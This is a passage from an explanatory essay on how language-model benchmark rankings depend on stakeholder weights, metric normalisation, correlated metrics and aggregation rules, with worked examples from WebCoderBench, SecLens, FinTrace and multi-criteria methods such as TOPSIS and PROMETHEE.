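and the new total is the sum over the nine perspectives. This assumes that the weights within each perspective stay in their pooled proportions, since Liu and colleagues do not publish those for each role.

For example, switching from pooled weights to the designers' weights raises the total for GPT-5-Codex-High, a version of GPT-5 for programming, from about 0 to 9.2. The contribution from visual quality rises from 2.30 to 5.3, from visual alignment from 1.80 to 3.4, and from maintainability from −7.52 to −4.4. Changes in the other six perspectives account for the rest.

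The next table shows this for the top ten systems in the published ranking, using each role's weights and then equal weights on the nine perspectives. Scores are in hundredths of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread, and 0 is average.

| System | Pooled | Developers | Quality assurance | Data scientists | Product managers | Operations | Legal | Designers | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
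| GPT-5-High | 13.8 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Manus | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| MiniMax Agent | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
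| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-Codex-High | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 9.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little, because the pooled weights implied by the published contributions differ slightly from those in the table of roles (14.1% instead of 13.8% for functional alignment, for example), and rounding adds a little more.

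GPT-5-High comes first and GLM-4.5 second in every column. For six of the seven roles, the top seven places are the same as in the published ranking, though Manus and MiniMax Agent are almost level for quality assurance. Each of these six rankings has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.98 with the published one. So does the ranking with equal weights, where the third and fourth systems are nearly tied. The same four systems always take the last four places.

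For most roles, an evaluator who skipped the survey and weighted the perspectives equally would have published nearly the same ranking.

Only the designers' weights change the ranking much. GPT-5-Codex-High rises from ninth to third, MiniMax Agent falls from sixth to ninth, and the correlation with the published ranking drops to 0.83. These weights come from two people, so they are weak evidence about designers in general, but they show that the ranking can change when a role's priorities are uneven enough.

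GPT-5-Codex-High places low in the published ranking because it writes few comments in its code. The metric for comments has a weight of only 5.3%, but it lowers the model's score by about 7 points. Without that loss, the model would have come fourth. A company that wants attractive web pages and never reads the code would probably not care how few comments it has.

The lead of GPT-5-High over GLM-4.5 is also less secure than it looks in the table. GLM-4.5 does much better on content quality and GPT-5-High on functional alignment, so moving 2.6 points of weight from functional alignment to content quality would put GLM-4.5 first. None of the seven roles' average weights shift that much, but many individual respondents' weights may well have, since moving a perspective up or down by one place in a person's answer changes its weight by 2.8 points.

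### The grouping of the metrics matters more

The grouping of metrics into perspectives strongly affects their weights, even before anyone answers the survey. If all perspectives count equally, each gets 11.1%. Functional alignment is the only metric in its perspective, so it keeps the full 11.1%, while the six visual quality metrics average 1.9% each. The two designers put visual quality at the top, but its metrics still average only 3.5% in their weights. Content alignment gets 9.7%, although they ranked it below the middle of the list.

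The appendix lists each system's average result on every metric, so readers can drop the grouping and weight all 24 metrics equally. GLM-4.5 then leads with 15.1, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with 6.9 and GPT-5-High with 3.2. MiniMax-M2 falls from third to about ninth. The three alignment metrics, on which GPT-5-High is strongest, together have 12.5% of the weight instead of 36%.

Two kinds of "equal weights" therefore give different winners, while the weights for all seven roles give the same one. Equal weights for all 24 metrics would be a poor choice, because doing what the user asked for matters more in a web application than having matching icons. But Liu and colleagues, not the survey respondents, chose how to group the metrics, and that grouping affects the top of the ranking more than any difference between lawyers and developers does.

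Part of GLM-4.5's lead in this calculation comes from metrics that seldom apply. For instance, most of the generated pages contain no images or videos, so their media quality can't be scored. Liu and colleagues reasonably leave such pages out of the average, but the metric keeps its full weight. GLM-4.5's excellent result for media quality is based on 147 of its 1,572 pages. Three of the four content metrics have this problem, and they supply nearly half of GLM-4.5's total. Removing all three still leaves GPT-5-High in third place.

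### Whose answers count for how much

The pooled weights also depend on how many people in each role answered, because Liu and colleagues gave one vote to each respondent who took more than two minutes. Operations staff have 28% of the votes and designers 1.4%. Leaving out the two designers would lower the weight of visual quality by less than 0.2 points.

Giving every respondent equal weight is sensible if the respondents are a fair sample of the people who will use the ranking. In a company survey, they may just be the people who had time to answer. Equal weighting also gives a role with few respondents almost no influence on the result, even when they know the most about the question.

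One remedy is to count every role equally. The evaluator averages the seven sets of weights, so each role contributes 14.3%. Because a weighted sum is linear, a system's new score is also the average of its seven role scores. In WebCoderBench, this raises the weight on visual quality from 9.0% to 10.3% but leaves the top seven places unchanged. GPT-5-High scores 14.2, GLM-4.5 scores 11.8, and GPT-5-Codex-High moves up one place to eighth.

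The drawback of giving each role equal weight is that one designer counts as much as 19 or 20 people in operations. If opinions vary about as much within each role as random rankings would, almost two-thirds of the chance variation in the final weights comes from the two designers. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides people into roles. Liu and colleagues put front-end and back-end developers together, and splitting them into two roles would double their combined influence even if no one changed an answer.

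A compromise is to blend each role's own weights with the pooled weights, giving the role's own weights a larger share when more of its members responded. One simple version sets that share to n/(n + 20) for a role with n respondents. The share would be 66% for operations staff and 9% for designers, so the designers' weight for visual quality would fall from 20.8% to about 10.1%. The 20 is a judgement about how far to trust small samples, and another evaluator could reasonably choose 10 or 50.

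The evaluator can also publish a separate score for each role. This suits readers who belong to one of the roles, and it avoids deciding how much a lawyer should count against a developer. But the small groups then become more of a problem. The designers' scores look exact but are based on the answers of two colleagues, and a designer reading them would need to see the number of respondents beside them to know that. Separate scores also don't resolve disagreement within a role, since the evaluator still has to average the answers of 39 operations staff.

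### Weighting the groups themselves

All these rules treat either people or roles as equals. An evaluator might think that some groups deserve a larger say because they know more or have more to lose. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a formula for giving groups unequal say. The paper aims to score how seriously an AI incident threatens democracy, but it too has to merge several groups' weights into one set.

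They name seven groups: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Each group proposes its own weights for the risks. The formula then gives each group k a share of the influence:

share of group k = e^u_k / (e^u_1 + e^u_2 + … + e^u_7)

This function, called softmax, turns any seven numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. u_k is the sum of three terms: how well the group's view fits a statistical model of severity based on past incidents, the group's expertise, and how directly the harm affects it. The expertise multiplier runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The harm multiplier runs from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities. The natural next step is to average the groups' proposed weights using these shares, though Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not write it out.

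Softmax magnifies small differences in u. If all seven groups have the same u, each gets 14% of the influence. If one group's u is higher by 1, its share rises to 31%, and if it is higher by 2, to 55%. In WebCoderBench, giving designers a 31% share would lift GPT-5-Codex-High to seventh place, and a 55% share would lift it to fifth. Sahoo and Chhawacharia give ranges for the multipliers but no way of measuring expertise or harm, so whoever supplies those numbers largely decides which group has the most influence.

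The term for past incidents is also questionable, because a group that worries about something that has not happened yet would probably fit the historical record badly and lose influence. Affected communities and academic researchers might both lose influence this way.

When the groups' weights differ too much, Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose that the groups deliberate and then check whether the disagreement changes the score. If the conflict remains, they use the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities instead of the weights. Checking whether a disagreement changes the result is also useful for model rankings. In WebCoderBench, product managers give functional alignment 17.3% of the weight and data scientists give it 11.5%, but they agree on the top seven systems.

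Sahoo and Chhawacharia defend all this as openly political, arguing that supposedly neutral scores hide the same choices. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to one person, one vote. However, they have not yet tried the formula on real cases. They acknowledge that groups might answer strategically and that it is unclear who may speak for a community. Strategic answers would also be easy in a Borda count. A developer who wants functional alignment to have the largest weight can rank the closest competing metric last, regardless of how important they think it is.

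Pooling survey answers cannot add the views of people who were never asked. Everyone in the WebCoderBench survey worked for one company, so it included no outside customers. Liu and colleagues did not report whether any respondent had a disability. The published scores imply a weight of about 3.5% for the metric that covers support for visually impaired users, such as text descriptions of images and keyboard navigation. People who cannot use a web page without these features might rank them first. To include such a group, the evaluator has to recruit its members or write a stakeholder profile for them, and a written profile contains only what the evaluator believes they want.

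## Putting metrics on one scale

Survey weights are unitless numbers applied to metrics with different units. An evaluator who gives accuracy and cost a weight of 0.5 each still has to decide how many percentage points of accuracy are worth a dollar. Choosing a normalisation method sets this rate, often without anyone noticing.

### Four methods and a newcomer

In an invented example, model P answers 90% of questions correctly and costs $0.50 per task, Q answers 84% correctly for $0.20, and R answers 70% correctly for $0.10. Accuracy and cost have equal weights.

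Min-max normalisation places each result between the worst and the best in the comparison:

min-max score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Q's accuracy becomes (84 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.70. For cost, where lower is better, the evaluator subtracts the scaled value from 1, which gives Q a score of 0.75.

A z-score measures how far a result is from the average, in standard deviations:

z-score = (x − mean) / standard deviation

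The average accuracy is 81.3 and the standard deviation is 8.4, so Q scores 0.32 on accuracy. It scores 0.39 on cost, with the sign flipped so that cheaper models score higher.

Fixed reference caps use limits that the evaluator sets in advance:

higher is better: min(x / cap, 1)

lower is better: 1 − min(x / cap, 1)

With caps of 100% and $1.00, Q scores 0.84 on accuracy and 0.80 on cost.

Ranks and win rates ignore how far apart the models' scores are. Q beats one of the other two models on each metric, so its win rate is 0.5 on both.

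Suppose we add a fourth model, S, with 86% accuracy at $2.10 per task. P dominates S because it is more accurate and cheaper. The table shows the composite scores before and after adding S.

| Method | P before | Q before | R before | P after | Q after | R after | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Z-score | −0.17 | **0.36** | −0.19 | **0.64** | 0.42 | −0.44 | −0.62 |
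| Fixed caps | 0.70 | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Adding S, which comes last under every method, moves P from behind Q to first place under min-max and z-scores, and breaks a three-way tie in P's favour under win rates. Only the fixed caps leave the existing scores unchanged.

The ranking of P and Q reversed because adding S changed the trade-off rate between accuracy and cost, even though both weights stayed at 0.5. Before S was added, min-max treated the range of accuracy (20 points) as equal to the range of cost ($0.40), so a point of accuracy was worth 2 cents. P is 6 points more accurate than Q and costs 30 cents more. Its accuracy lead was worth only 12 cents, so Q ranked higher. S stretched the range of cost to $2.00, which made a point worth 10 cents and P's lead worth 60 cents, so P ranked higher.

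Fixed caps prevent this, but the evaluator sets the trade-off rate by choosing the cap. Lowering the cap from $1.00 to $0.50 reduces the value of a point of accuracy from one cent to half a cent, and R wins with a score of 0.75 to Q's 0.72.

In *SecLens*, Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) score how well language models find security flaws in code, with five sets of weights for roles such as head of security and chief AI officer. Their scores use fixed caps, including $0.50 and 120 seconds per task. They rightly point out that a model's score therefore does not change when other models are added or removed.

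But some of their caps are far from the results. Their metric for quality per dollar has a cap of 100, but when models got the code directly in the prompt, the best of the eight with cost data reached only 0.042, so all eight score almost zero. The metric accounts for 8 of the 65 weight points available to the chief AI officer in that test, so it lowers each model's score by about 12 points out of 100 and barely separates them. The cap of $0.50 per task for cost is too low to separate some models. When models could search the code with tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1.58 per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $0.89, so both get zero for cost.

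An evaluator can also take the range from each model's own results. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) does this for answer length. It scores each answer by where its length falls between the model's own shortest and longest answers, then combines that score with correctness to measure efficiency. Adding another model doesn't change these scores, but they can't show which model is more verbose. If one model's answers run from 50 to 100 words and another's from 500 to 1,000, and the lengths are distributed the same way within each range, both models get the same length scores.

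### From stated weight to effective weight

A ranking depends only on the differences between models. For two models A and B, the difference in a weighted sum is

w₁(x₁ of A − x₁ of B) + w₂(x₂ of A − x₂ of B) + …

If every model has the same result on a metric, that metric adds nothing to the difference between any two models' combined scores, so it cannot change the order even with a weight of 0.9. A metric with a small weight can still decide the order if the models differ enough on it.

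The variance of the composite, the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, shows how much each metric contributes to the differences. For two metrics with variances V₁ and V₂,

variance of composite = w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂ + 2w₁w₂C

where C is the covariance. It is positive when models that do well on one metric tend to do well on the other, and negative when they tend to do badly on it. With more metrics, every pair adds a covariance term of this kind.

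Giving each metric its own variance term and half of every covariance term it shares splits the total into one part per metric. Divided by the total, that part is the metric's effective weight:

effective weight of metric 1 = (w₁²V₁ + w₁w₂C) / variance of composite

The general form is the covariance of wᵢxᵢ with the composite, divided by the composite's variance. Effective weights always sum to 1.

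Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 point, while speed has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 20 points. If they are uncorrelated, safety contributes 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 to the variance of the combined score and speed contributes 0.2² × 400 = 16, so the effective weight of safety is 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, it rises to 11%, because faster models also tend to be safer. If the correlation is −0.5, it is −7%, so safer models tend to rank lower. Each extra point of safety still adds 0.8 points to a model's score, but the slower replies that tend to come with it lower the score by more.

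### What happens in published indices

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared stated weights with measured influence in six published indices of countries and universities. They credit effective weights to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang (1968), but object that these weights can be negative, which a share of variance should not be. Their own measure is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one metric were held fixed. When the relationship between the metric and the composite is linear, this fraction equals the squared correlation between the two.

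In their opening example, a university dean wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally, so she converts them to z-scores and averages them. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for each of them and only 0.23 for publications. Publications therefore have about a third of the influence of teaching, even though the weights and spreads are equal.

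The 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries, gave income a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%. Paruolo and colleagues found that holding income constant would reduce the index's variance by 84%, and holding enrolment constant would reduce it by 81%. People in rich countries also tend to live longer, and literacy and enrolment tend to be higher there, so each metric puts countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the weights have little effect in such cases.

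The mismatch can also go the other way. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the measured influence, after rescaling the influences to sum to 1. Employers' opinions had a weight of 10% and about 24% of the influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components weights of 2/7 each. Holding one of these two constant would remove about two thirds of the index's variance, and holding the other constant would remove less than a tenth, because some of the components correlate negatively. Weights and influence matched in the 2010 Human Development Index, whose three equally weighted components all had an influence between 0.84 and 0.90.

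One remedy is to find the weights that produce the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for this and applied it to the five indices that use a weighted sum. For four of them, the only solution included negative weights, so a country or university would lose points for improving on something the index is supposed to reward. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution without negative weights, and there the two components meant to have equal influence would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

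Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, let a computer search for the weights that come closest. It minimises

sum over metrics of (intended share of influence − measured share)²

They also separate the influence a metric has by itself from the influence it has through its correlation with other metrics. They predict the metric from all the others, then check how well the part that the prediction misses explains the composite. If nearly all of a metric's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect. In *A framework based on statistical analysis and stakeholders' preferences to inform weighting*, Linden, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) likewise link the strength of an indicator's correlations to the information it passes to the composite.

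Whether an evaluator should correct the weights depends on what respondents meant by them. Someone who divides 100 points among metrics may well expect a metric with 30 points to have 30% of the influence. But if respondents gave trade-off rates, as in swing weighting, a metric can properly have less influence than its weight suggests. If models barely differ on safety, raising its weight until it has 30% of the influence would let tiny differences in safety outweigh large ones in accuracy.

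Corrected weights are also less stable for language models than for countries, because a model comparison often has only about a dozen entries and each new model changes the variances and covariances. Paruolo and colleagues had 142 countries for the 2009 index. Accuracy and low cost also often conflict in language models, and that conflict is the main reason a buyer needs weights. Becker and colleagues, however, regard negative correlations between metrics as a sign of a conceptual problem and cite the advice to show such metrics side by side instead of adding them up.

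### Z-scores over outputs

Liu and colleagues used z-scores in WebCoderBench to put its metrics on a comparable scale and bring out the effect of the survey weights. But they calculated the mean and standard deviation over individual web applications, then averaged each model's z-scores. The applications' scores therefore have the same spread on every metric, but the spread of the models' averages can still differ greatly between metrics.

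Suppose two models average 40 and 60 on one metric, and each model's outputs have a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation over all outputs is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the models' average z-scores are −0.71 and 0.71. On another metric, the models average 49 and 51, with a standard deviation of 20 within each model. The standard deviation over all outputs is then about 20, and the average z-scores are −0.05 and 0.05. With equal weights, the first metric separates the two models 14 times as much as the second.

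The same thing happens in the published results. The table shows each perspective's stated weight, the gap between its largest and smallest contributions to any system's total (in hundredths of a standard deviation), and the effective weight those contributions imply.

| Perspective | Stated weight (%) | Gap between systems | Effective weight (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | 13.8 | 16.6 | 29 |
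| Content alignment | 12.5 | 10.6 | 18 |
| Content quality | 12.1 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Code quality | 12.0 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Performance | 11.5 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Accessibility | 9.9 | 3.8 | −1 |
| Visual alignment | 9.7 | 9.0 | 16 |
| Maintainability | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14 |
| Visual quality | 9.0 | 4.8 | 6 |

Code quality has a larger stated weight than maintainability but less than half the effective weight. The three alignment perspectives together have 36% of the stated weight and about 62% of the effective weight. Accessibility has a slightly negative effective weight, partly because the winner, GPT-5-High, has the worst accessibility result.

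Standardising over outputs explains only part of this. Code quality averages five metrics, whose differences partly cancel out, while each alignment perspective has only one. GPT-4o also has a large effect, because its total is so far below the rest that it accounts for three quarters of the variance. Leaving it out roughly doubles the effective weights of code quality, visual quality and content quality, and lowers that of visual alignment to about 10%. Functional alignment still has the largest effective weight, at about 25%.

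Liu and colleagues could have calculated the z-scores from the 14 systems' averages instead. Every metric would then have the same spread between systems, but adding a new system would change all the scores. A metric on which the systems barely differ would also count as much as one that clearly separates them, even though some of those small differences would be noise.

### Counting the same thing twice

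Halder and colleagues use a simpler measure of which metrics separate the models for each role:

impact = weight × variance between models

Multiplying a metric's weight by its variance correctly gives no impact to a metric on which all models score alike. But a weighted sum multiplies each metric's variance by the square of its weight. A metric with a weight of 0.4 and a variance of 1 therefore gets the same impact score as one with a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 4, although the first adds 0.16 to the composite's variance and the second adds only 0.04.

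The measure also omits covariance, so it treats the metrics as unrelated. This hides a large overlap in the profile for a head of security. Recall, the share of vulnerable code that a model flags, has 8 of the 80 weight points, recall weighted by severity has 10, and recall on critical and high-severity flaws has 8. No single metric in the profile has more than 10 points, but missed vulnerabilities affect 26 points through these three metrics alone.

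The three metrics share data. Of the 203 vulnerable code samples in the test, 99 have a critical or high-severity flaw. Those 99 determine all of the third metric, 63% of the severity-weighted one and 49% of plain recall. A head of security might want missed flaws to count this heavily, but would have to add up the overlapping rows to see that they do.

Şenol and colleagues found a similar overlap when they scored seven models on six dimensions of reasoning. Two of the dimensions, correctness and consistency (how often three attempts at the same question give the same final answer), had a correlation of 0.93 across four test sets. In the profile that puts accuracy first, they therefore gave correctness a weight of 0.50 and consistency only 0.10, explaining that similar weights would largely count one signal twice.

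The overlap remains in the "balanced" profile, which still gives each dimension a weight of 1/6. Robustness is the share of correct answers that stay correct when the question is reworded, and a wrong answer scores zero on efficiency. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency have two thirds of the stated weight, but their combined effective weight, calculated from the published averages for the seven models, is about 98%. The stability of the reasoning text has an effective weight of about 7%, and its logical coherence −4%. The profile therefore ranks these models almost entirely by how often they answer correctly and by measures that correlate with it.

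Two highly correlated metrics can each deserve their full weight if they measure different properties. For example, a firm that needs the same answer every time may care about correctness and consistency, and counting both reflects what it wants even if capable models tend to be good at both. The case for a lower weight is stronger when two metrics overlap by definition, like the recall metrics in SecLens, or when respondents rated them without knowing they were correlated.

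Equal weights can also give one way of measuring more influence than another. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models use financial data tools, and took the plain average of nine metrics. A program calculates three of them: whether the model chose the right tools, how few steps it took and whether it avoided repeated calls. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges the other six, which include the relevance of each step and the quality of the final answer. The judge's scores therefore carry two thirds of the weight. If they favour a certain style of answer, that bias can affect six metrics at once. Sonnet 4.6 itself came second in the ranking.

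The effective weights are even more lopsided. In the published results, the six judged metrics have about 80% of the effective weight and the choice of tools has about 21%. The other two metrics, for few steps and no repetition, have a combined stated weight of 22% but an effective weight of about zero. Scores for avoiding repetition range only from 0.906 to 1, so the largest possible difference adds 0.01 to an overall score that ranges from 0.41 to 0.79. Few steps are also a poor sign of quality here. The lowest-ranked model, Qwen-3.5-9B, got perfect scores on both metrics by hardly using the tools.

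The judge's marks run from 1 to 5, and recalculated overall scores match the published ones only if Cao and colleagues divided those marks by 5. The worst possible mark then counts as 0.2 instead of 0, so the judged metrics use only four fifths of the scale. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would widen the gap between the first and last models from 0.38 to 0.45, but all 13 models would keep their places.

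## Adding the metrics up, and the alternatives

Once the metrics share a scale, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. Most evaluators use the weighted sum, but other rules can produce a different winner from the same results and weights.

### What the weighted sum assumes

In the opening example, model A scored 90 on accuracy, 60 on safety and 50 on speed. B scored 75, 85 and 60, and C scored 70, 65 and 95. Suppose a stakeholder weights accuracy at 0.6, safety at 0.25 and speed at 0.15. One point of accuracy is then worth 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 points of safety, so A's 15-point lead over B on accuracy is worth 36 points of safety. A point of speed is worth 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 points of safety, so B's leads of 25 points on safety and 10 on speed are worth 31 points of safety in total. A therefore ranks first, with a weighted total of 76.5 to B's 75.3 and C's 72.5.

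The rate of 2.4 is the same whether safety falls from 95 or from 25. A model can therefore make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. A new model with 100 for accuracy, 90 for speed and 20 for safety would score 78.5 and rank first.

The weighted sum also assumes that the worth of a gain on one metric does not depend on the level of another. Ten extra points of speed add 1.5 to the score whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10%, although most people would value the speed less in the second case. One way to avoid this is to build the dependence into the metric, as Şenol and colleagues did by giving wrong answers zero for efficiency.

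Both assumptions matter less when the models have similar scores. If every candidate scores between 85 and 90 on accuracy and between 90 and 95 on safety, a constant rate is probably a fair approximation of what a stakeholder would accept.

The weighted sum is also easy to explain, because each score splits into one part per metric. In *HugSelect*, Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason for a tool that recommends models from a catalogue of 71,274. They point out that users can change their priorities without pairwise comparisons of criteria or complicated calibration.

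### Multiplying instead of adding

A weighted geometric mean makes weaknesses harder to offset:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ

Under the same weights, B now ranks first at 74.8, ahead of A at 74.5 and C at 71.9. The imagined model that scores 20 for safety drops from first place to last, at 65.8.

With the geometric mean, the trade-off rate is constant in percentages, so a 1% gain in accuracy offsets a loss of about 2.4% in safety. In points, the rate depends on the model. One point of accuracy offsets 1.6 points of safety for A, which has the lower safety score, and 2.7 for B. The correction is small when no result is very low. Under the three sets of weights in the opening example, the geometric mean gives the same winners as the weighted sum, though A's lead over B under the accuracy-heavy weights shrinks from 2 points to 0.2.

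A geometric mean cannot use z-scores, because some of them are negative. A single zero also makes the whole score zero, so it works poorly with min-max normalisation, which gives the worst model on each metric a zero. In the example, A is worst on safety and speed and C is worst on accuracy, so both would score zero and B would win whatever the weights.

### When "most important" means a requirement

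An evaluator can also set a minimum score for a metric. If a model must score at least 70 for safety, A and C are excluded and B wins under any weights. With a minimum of 65, only A is excluded.

A lawyer who calls safety the most important metric may have such a minimum in mind, where the firm cannot use a model that scores below 70, but above 70 other things matter more. No weight can represent this. Suppose one model scores 69 on safety and 100 on everything else, and another scores 70 on safety and 0 on everything else. The weighted sum ranks the second model higher only if one point of safety outweighs 100 points on all the other metrics together, which takes a safety weight above 0.99. But with that weight, one point of safety also decides between models that score 98 and 99, a difference the lawyer hardly cares about.

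The WebCoderBench survey did not let respondents set a minimum requirement. A respondent who needs keyboard navigation to use a web page could only rank accessibility first, and GPT-5-High still won despite having the worst accessibility result. An evaluator can avoid this by first asking whether respondents would reject any model that scored below a certain level, and then collecting weights to rank the models that pass.

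Minimums also have a drawback, because a tiny difference near the cutoff decides whether a model passes. If the safety test has 200 prompts and the minimum is 70%, a model that would behave safely 72% of the time in the long run still has about a one in four chance of failing.

### TOPSIS and PROMETHEE

Decision analysts have developed many other rules. TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to an Ideal Solution, ranks models by their distance from an imaginary ideal:

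1. Divide each result by the square root of the sum of all models' squared results on that metric. For accuracy this is √(90² + 75² + 70²) = 136.5, so A gets 0.66.
2. Multiply by the weights.
3. Build an ideal model from the best value on each metric and a worst model from the lowest values.
4. Measure each model's straight-line distance to both.
5. Calculate the score: distance to worst / (distance to ideal + distance to worst).

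With the stakeholder's weights, A is 0.075 from the ideal and 0.088 from the worst, which gives it a score of 0.54. B scores 0.42 and C 0.37. A ranks first despite having the lowest safety and speed, so TOPSIS still lets one strength make up for other weaknesses. *RankLLM* uses TOPSIS to rank six language models on sentiment analysis of Twitter posts. It also scores combinations of model and prompt to show how much the prompt matters.

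PROMETHEE II compares the models in pairs:

1. For each pair and each metric, turn the better model's lead into a preference between 0 and 1. The simplest version, the "usual" function, gives 1 for any lead, however small.
2. Add up the preferences using the weights. A beats B on accuracy, so A's preference over B is 0.6, and B's over A is 0.4.
3. Average each model's preferences over its rivals, and subtract the average of their preferences over it.

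B comes first with 0.25, followed by A with 0.20 and C with −0.45, even though A beats both B and C by 0.6 to 0.4. B overtakes A because it beats C by a larger margin, 0.85 to 0.15. If C were removed, A would rank first.

The result also depends on the preference function. A Gaussian function counts small leads for less:

preference = 1 − e^(−d²/(2s²))

Here d is the lead and s is a scale that the evaluator chooses. With s = 10, B's 5-point lead over C on accuracy counts as 0.12 instead of 1, and A moves back into first place. The table compares all these rules on the same results and weights.

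| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | **76.5** | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 74.5 | **74.8** | 71.9 |
| Weighted sum, safety at least 70 | out | **75.3** | out |
| TOPSIS | **0.54** | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| PROMETHEE II, any lead counts fully | 0.20 | **0.25** | −0.45 |
| PROMETHEE II, Gaussian | **0.22** | 0.01 | −0.24 |

### The same methods on real models

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used multi-criteria methods of this kind to build xLLMBench, a framework for user-defined trade-offs. They tested it on one metric across several datasets and on several metrics within one dataset. Some language models kept the same rank throughout. Others changed rank considerably when the researchers dropped correlated datasets, switched to datasets free of contamination (test material that models may have seen in training), or shifted the focus to fairness. The rankings were robust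 in their sensitivity analysis, so the large changes came from changing what the ranking covered.

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) compared the methods directly in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*. They ranked text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They used the weighted sum, TOPSIS, both versions of PROMETHEE II, and VIKOR, which considers a model's single worst weighted shortfall as well as the total. They combined each method with three sets of weights, giving 15 ranking schemes. The criteria were datasets, and the weights were either equal or calculated from the scores, so no stakeholders took part.

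Clear winners ranked first under all 15 schemes, as Qwen3-Embedding-8B did in English classification across ten datasets. But in a task that involves judging how two English texts are related, PROMETHEE II with the "usual" preference function ranked the five leading models much lower than the other methods did, probably because this function penalises a model as heavily for losing narrowly on a dataset as for losing by a wide margin. The study's rankings agreed well with the public leaderboard's average for classification (correlations of 0.93 to 0.97), but much less for English clustering (0.45 to 0.72).

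The weights affected the rankings too. One scheme, MEREC, gives a dataset more weight the more its removal would change the models' overall scores. Under most schemes Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached the top ten in six of nine English tasks, but under MEREC it did so in only two or three.

Some of the stability that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues report is automatic. Of the 39 combinations of language and task with any data, 11 have only one dataset, so every scheme has to rank the models by their results on it. The study still marks these combinations as robust to the choice of ranking scheme.

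### Metrics as voters

Another approach treats each metric's ranking of the models as a vote, ignoring the size of the differences in score. One model beats another if more metrics rank it higher. In the three-model example, B beats both A and C by two metrics to one, and C beats A, so the order is B, C, A.

A majority does not always produce an order. *Beyond Arrow* gives a case from HELM's results on Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU:

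| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no majority winner. A search through combinations of three metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

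The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging rankings avoids every problem of this sort. With three or more models and at least two metrics, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

- No single metric always decides the result.
- If every metric puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on any other model.

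Majority voting meets these conditions but sometimes gives a cycle instead of a ranking. Win rates always give a ranking but break the last condition, as PROMETHEE II did when including C put B ahead of A.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum with fixed caps escapes it because it uses the size of the differences.

### Diversity against stability

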